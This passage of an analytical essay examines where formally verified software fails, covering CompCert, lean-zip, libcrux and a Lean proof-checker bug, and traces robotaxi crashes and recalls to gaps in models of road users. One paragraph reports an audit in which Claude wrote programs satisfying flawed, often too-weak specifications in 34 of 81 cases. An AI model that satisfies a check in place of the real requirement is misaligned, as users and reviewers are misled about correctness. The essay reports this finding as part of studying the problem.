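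Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time searching for wrong-code errors in CompCert and found none in its verified optimization stages, though every other compiler they tested had such errors in those stages. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and its main developer responded by extending the proofs to part of that code.

Csmith found further problems in CompCert after its developers added a new integer type. A reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, apparently from a CompCert developer, describes missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. This is inconvenient but much less dangerous than silently producing a wrong program.

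### Software that AI writes and proves

In a similar later case, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes how a Claude agent searched lean-zip for bugs. To keep the agent from knowing that the code was verified, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

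The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest integer that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. A malicious 156-byte file could therefore make the program write past the end of its memory block. The other bug was in the unverified code that reads archive files. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size could crash the program.

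In a presentation, Lean's developers (Lean, 2026) describe the AI as having "proved the code correct". The theorem they display is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. It does not cover files made by an attacker, which the compressor would never produce.

The developers of the cryptographic library libcrux and a critic disagree about whether failures stay outside the verified code. Bhargavan, whose company develops libcrux, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, contradicted him the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026).

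In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) now counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in the verified specifications and proofs, such as a wrong definition of multiplication. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether "verified code" includes the specification, a distinction that hardly matters to users.

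Bhargavan reports two specification errors in nine years of HACL*, an older cryptographic library, and more frequent bugs in the unverified code that connects it to different machines.

Specification errors matter more because AI can produce so many proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a 2026 audit of verified programming tasks, tested models on 81 flawed specifications. Claude detected the flaw in 44 cases while attempting a proof, but in 34 it produced a program that satisfied the flawed specification. It did so in 13 of the 17 cases where the specification was too weak, for example because it omitted a constraint, and in 21 of the 64 cases with other flaws. An omitted requirement is hard to notice because it usually makes the proof easier.

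The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept an invalid short proof of the theorem. The bug, since fixed, affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A second, independently written checker can expose such errors. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built two verified checkers for each proof format, and disagreements between the two revealed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But both checkers can share a mistake in the specification.

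### The price of modeling the interfaces

Across these cases, most of the known failures lay in specifications, tools and the code around the proofs. This supports the systems theorists' view of where to look, but it does not show that the interactions were too obscure to model. Chapar's developers could have learned from UDP's manual that packets can go missing, and Ariane's engineers knew both the 16-bit limit and the trajectory.

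IronFleet shows that modeling an interface was practical even then. Its developers proved that every message would fit in a network packet, although they had to limit the size of stored data. Verdi's developers did not prove this, and oversized messages crashed its servers. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no interface bugs in it.

These boundaries also contain little code. In the three distributed systems, the specifications, interface code and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines. HACL* has 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code and 135,000 lines generated from verified code, so the unverified part is about 1.3 percent of the total. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for such boundaries that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had already found. It might have detected fewer if they had built it before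 finding them.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but specifying and proving the code revealed missing safety annotations and incorrect descriptions of what functions require.

AI has also reduced the work of modeling. *Specula* (2026) reports that its tool, which generates formal models of existing code, found 249 bugs in 48 systems. Of these, 207 were new, and developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. The effort required is therefore becoming a poor reason to leave documented software interfaces out of a model.

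Undocumented behavior is harder to include in a model. A library that Chapar used kept the beginning of any message that was too large to send and could attach it to the next message. The servers then stored data that no user had sent. The library's manual did not mention this, so a developer who modeled everything in the manual would still have missed it. Fonseca and colleagues found it by testing the real software.

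Teams can also remove an interaction from a specification after a proof exposes it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a team under pressure to release may weaken a specification until the proof succeeds, and recommends reviewing specification changes as strictly as code changes. On Ariane 5, such a review would have had to question the partners' agreement to leave the trajectory out of the specification.

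## Autonomous vehicle incidents traced to gaps in models of road users

Accident and recall reports on automated cars often state what the software predicted another road user would do and what the road user did instead. We can then ask whether engineers could have written the failed assumption into a contract beforehand.

The car's software predicts how other road users will move, and it can be wrong like any other component. Whether engineers could have caught a wrong prediction in simulation depends on their environment model. Companies rarely publish these models, so we have to infer from the reports what the models allowed.

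### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. In its final report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed how the software had represented her.

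The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from almost 110 meters away. It had to classify an object before it could predict the object's path. It normally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's past positions.

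The automated driving system switched several times between classifying the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or traveling along the next lane.

The software recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The operator, who had been watching a television show on a phone, received no alert when the delay began. By then, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, and its software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car was still traveling at 63 km/h when it hit the woman.

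Within those limits, the car needed about 41 meters to stop. It could have stopped in time if the software had recognized the danger 2.1 seconds before impact, 3.5 seconds after it first detected her.

Engineers could have written at least three relevant contracts beforehand. One could have guaranteed that the perception system would keep an object's track when its class changed, as Uber's software did after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

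Uber could have written down its planning software's assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Anyone checking this assumption against the route, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, would have found four signs on the median forbidding people to cross there, next to a brick pattern that looked like a path.

The one-second delay also rested on the assumption that the operator was watching the road. She had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. A camera in the car recorded this, but Uber rarely checked such recordings.

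The Volvo's built-in emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's walk and reduced the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. It was off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Engineers had therefore noticed that the two braking systems could interact, but they prevented this by disabling a safeguard they did not fully replace.

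The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the crash was an unanticipated interaction. According to the same report, the software might have predicted the woman's crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The model of pedestrians was therefore incomplete, and the software made the gap much worse by discarding her earlier tracks.

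### Wrong predictions about vehicles in plain view

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 16 km/h. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus had pulled out in front of the car, and its rear section then hid its front section. The software kept predicting the motion of the hidden front section and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed.

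Even without considering articulated buses, engineers could have written a contract that required the prediction to stay close to what the sensors measured. If a bus slows at 2 m/s², a constant-speed prediction is off by 1 m/s after half a second. A runtime monitor with a 1 m/s limit could then have switched the car to the measured speed.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* calls the bus's behavior "reasonable and predictable". Cruise simulated similar situations after the crash, so its simulator could evidently represent all the elements involved, which makes the crash an unforeseen consequence.

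Cruise also says the problem was exceptionally rare, noting that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision. But the faulty code was introduced in a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before then are not evidence of how often the fault would cause a crash.

In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were minor. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes them to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move.

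The failed assumption was probably that a towed vehicle follows the one towing it. Because this is nearly always true, an engineer might have written it down without seeing a problem. A contract requiring the car to stay clear of any occupied space, whatever the object there was expected to do, would have been more useful. The collisions are probably best classified as an unanticipated interaction between the two trucks and the lane layout.

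The second collision also shows a disadvantage of fleets. We can infer little about the next human driver from one driver's misjudgment, but all 444 recalled cars had the same software gap. Any of them could make the same mistake when coming up behind such a pickup, however rare those pickups are.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem in Las Vegas in April 2025. Its robotaxi predicted that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other driver stopped to let it pass. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls the robotaxi's error an "inaccurately confident prediction".

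Drivers commonly creep and stop at driveways, often because of the approaching car. The robotaxi needed a plan that would also work if the other driver gave way. Until the software was ready, Zoox ran its driverless cars only in areas with speeds below 40 mph (64 km/h), because its analysis showed that the error occurred only at higher speeds.

### A person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 meters while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

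| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 s before | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, which the software does not consider |
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 2.0 s before | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid her |
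| 0.25 s before | The software commands braking |
| 1.78 s after | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s after | The car starts to pull over |

Although the software predicted a path for each road user, it did not consider what would happen if two of them collided.

The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes it to software that misread the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic. That response is safe only if nobody is under the car. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

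A contract for pulling over could have included the assumption that the car had accounted for every person it had detected nearby in the previous ten seconds. The pedestrian would have violated this assumption, so the car would have stayed where it was. The contract would not have needed to mention a Nissan or a person thrown between lanes. An STPA analyst who asks when a command to pull over would be unsafe might well arrive at the same condition.

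The consultants found no hardware or software failure. The case supports the systems theorists in that the car did what its designers had programmed it to do after a side collision. But I would count the misread impact as a wrong output from a component.

The Nissan driver hit the pedestrian first and fled, and under rules such as RSS that driver would probably be responsible for starting the sequence. But the dragging was a separate hazard that only Cruise could have removed.

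Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles with that software would have between one and ten such collisions on average.

### School buses and a wrong answer

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December 2025. Five happened in November, after a software update meant to fix the problem.

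Many of the cars did detect the need to slow down or stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes one that slowed to 8 km/h in September and then continued while the bus's stop arm was still out. The missing contract would have been simple to write, because the law already requires drivers to stay stopped. This looks like an unforeseen consequence, since the model included school buses and the requirement existed.

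The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different error, which occurred on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and these findings are preliminary.

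Here the car had stopped correctly, and the human component gave the wrong output. If the engineers had assumed that assistants always answer correctly, this was an unanticipated interaction. To write a realistic contract, they would need the assistants' error rate. If a fleet asked 100 such questions a day and assistants wrongly answered "No" to 1 percent of them, one car a day would pass a bus illegally.

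Requiring two assistants to agree before a car moves would cut violations to about one every 100 days if the assistants' errors were independent. But two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake. The second check would also double the assistants' workload, which can create another hazard.

### Hundreds of cars asking for help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

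In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped by dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) seems to have counted stops as cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

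SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

Each car relied on the assumption that help would arrive promptly, which was normally true but depended on how many other cars were requesting it. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, there is little delay. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to be answered. The stranded cars also slow traffic, which may lead other cars to request help.

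Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem, which arose when many cars sent requests to the same queue. If Waymo's model left out that queue, the interaction was unanticipated. A contract could have limited the number of simultaneous requests or required enough assistants to handle a citywide power cut.

Waymo could also have monitored the assumption. Some traffic signals had gone dark by noon, five hours before the requests rose far above their usual volume. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation.

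Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits the systems theorists' view that the analysis should include operators and managers. Stanford CIS also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

### Wrong models and missing interactions

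| Incident | Assumption that failed | Could engineers have written it down? | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and the operator is watching | Yes, and evidence against it was available | Unanticipated interaction |
| Cruise and the bus, 2023 | The rear of a bus follows the predicted path of its hidden front | Yes, as a limit on prediction error | Unforeseen consequence |
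| Waymo and the pickup, 2023 | A towed vehicle follows its tow truck | Yes, but it would have looked true | Unanticipated interaction |
| Cruise and the pedestrian, 2023 | Nobody is under the car when it pulls over | Yes, as a condition for moving | Unanticipated interaction |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | The car knows when it may move, and assistants answer correctly | Yes, but the assistants' error rate requires data | Unforeseen consequence, plus a probable unanticipated interaction |
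| Waymo in the power cut, 2025 | Help arrives promptly | Yes, with a limit on simultaneous requests | Unanticipated interaction |

These incidents all involved familiar things, such as pedestrians, buses, tow trucks and power cuts, so a longer list of objects would probably have done little to prevent them. The six well-documented cases are not a random sample, but several later recalls also involved familiar hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns a Zoox car that drove into heavy smoke at a fire, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones.

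The remedy depends on whether engineers had a wrong model of a road user or had left out an interaction. They knew about road users like the articulated bus, the school bus and the car in the driveway, but modelled them wrongly. Engineers can find such errors by comparing predictions with recordings, because every drive past a bus tests the bus model.

Recording more driving helps less when a model is missing an interaction. Millions of ordinary trips would show how the Nissan and the pedestrian move separately, and how quickly an assistant responds to one car. Someone still has to consider what happens if the Nissan hits the pedestrian, or if hundreds of cars request help at once. The Tempe crash falls somewhere between these groups, because the software modeled pedestrians but not pedestrians crossing at that spot.

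Sometimes the model is adequate but the response is wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says Waymo cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, a problem that better perception alone would not have fixed.

No case in the table stems mainly from an unanticipated requirement. That may be because recall reports describe departures from behavior someone already expected of the car. A recall by Zoox comes closer. In an April 2024 case of phantom braking, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist in the next lane, and a motorcycle hit it from behind.

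### What hindsight does

After an incident, we know which assumption to look for, but engineers beforehand may have had thousands of others to consider. If a team imagines 2,000 equally strange situations and one of them occurs, critics will find that one easy to foresee. Before the incident, though, they would have had to take the other 1,999 just as seriously.

How foreseeable an incident seems also depends on how we describe it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence, with the Nissan throwing her into the next lane, was unlikely. It is much easier to foresee that someone might be under a car after a collision, and the contract for pulling over needs only this general description.

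A fairer test of foreseeability is what evidence existed before each incident. The signs and the brick path made the Tempe crash foreseeable. The wrong answer about the school bus was at least partly foreseeable, since Waymo knew by January 2026 that its cars were having trouble with school buses. Before the big power cut, Waymo had seen its confirmation requests work during smaller ones, so it knew that power cuts generated requests, but not that the system would be overwhelmed. The case for foreseeability is weakest for the towed pickup, because nothing in the recall report suggests an earlier warning.

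In May 2025, 19 months after the Cruise dragging, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car. Zoox already had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted its staff, which covered part of the hazard. Judging the remaining gap requires hardly any allowance for hindsight, because the whole industry knew by then that a car should not set off after a collision until it has located the person.

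Hindsight also makes repairs look better than they are. Uber and Cruise each said their new software would have handled the accident that prompted it. That is the one situation the engineers were certain to test, and a fix for known cases may not cover new ones, as Waymo's first school bus update showed.

### Crash rates despite incomplete models

A car with an incomplete model may still be safer than a human driver, whose model is also incomplete. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) also reports the figure Waymo cited in the school bus dispute, twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This is the strongest evidence here that a fleet can do well despite gaps in its models, though the figure comes from the company and covers only one type of crash.

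Such comparisons divide crashes by miles driven. The human figure should come from the same cities and similar roads, because pedestrians are common downtown and rare on freeways. If half the miles in the human benchmark were on freeways with no pedestrian crashes, the benchmark would be half the true city rate, and a robotaxi that drove only in the city would look half as safe as it was relative to human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, while people do not report every minor crash to the police, which also makes human drivers look safer than they are.

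A ratio of crash rates is less precise when it is based on few crashes. Suppose robotaxis had 5 pedestrian injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. Accounting only for chance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of human to robotaxi crashes would run from about 5 to 37, and even the low end would be a large improvement.

Deaths are much harder to compare. By December 2025 Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have about a 37 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without a fatal crash.

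A low average can also hide a specific weakness. Koopman's rough calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* puts Waymo's rate of school bus violations at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Waymo's overall injury rate could still be low. Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrian injuries caused by human drivers involves a stopped school bus. If robotaxis caused ten times as many of these injuries and a twelfth as many of the rest, they would still injure almost 11 times fewer pedestrians overall.

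The school bus problem would hardly justify taking every Waymo car off the road, but the low average is a poor reason to reject a narrower restriction, such as the one Austin's school district requested.

Software updates make past crash rates less reliable as predictions. Waymo's school bus recall covers software released on or after August 20, 2025, which suggests that the fault was new. If it was, the miles driven before that date could not have revealed it. Koopman makes the same point about safety claims based on mileage.

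Driving slowly can limit the harm from behavior that the car did not predict. In January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph (31 km/h). Federal investigators are still examining the collision.

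Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay during the power cut and the 19 school bus violations.
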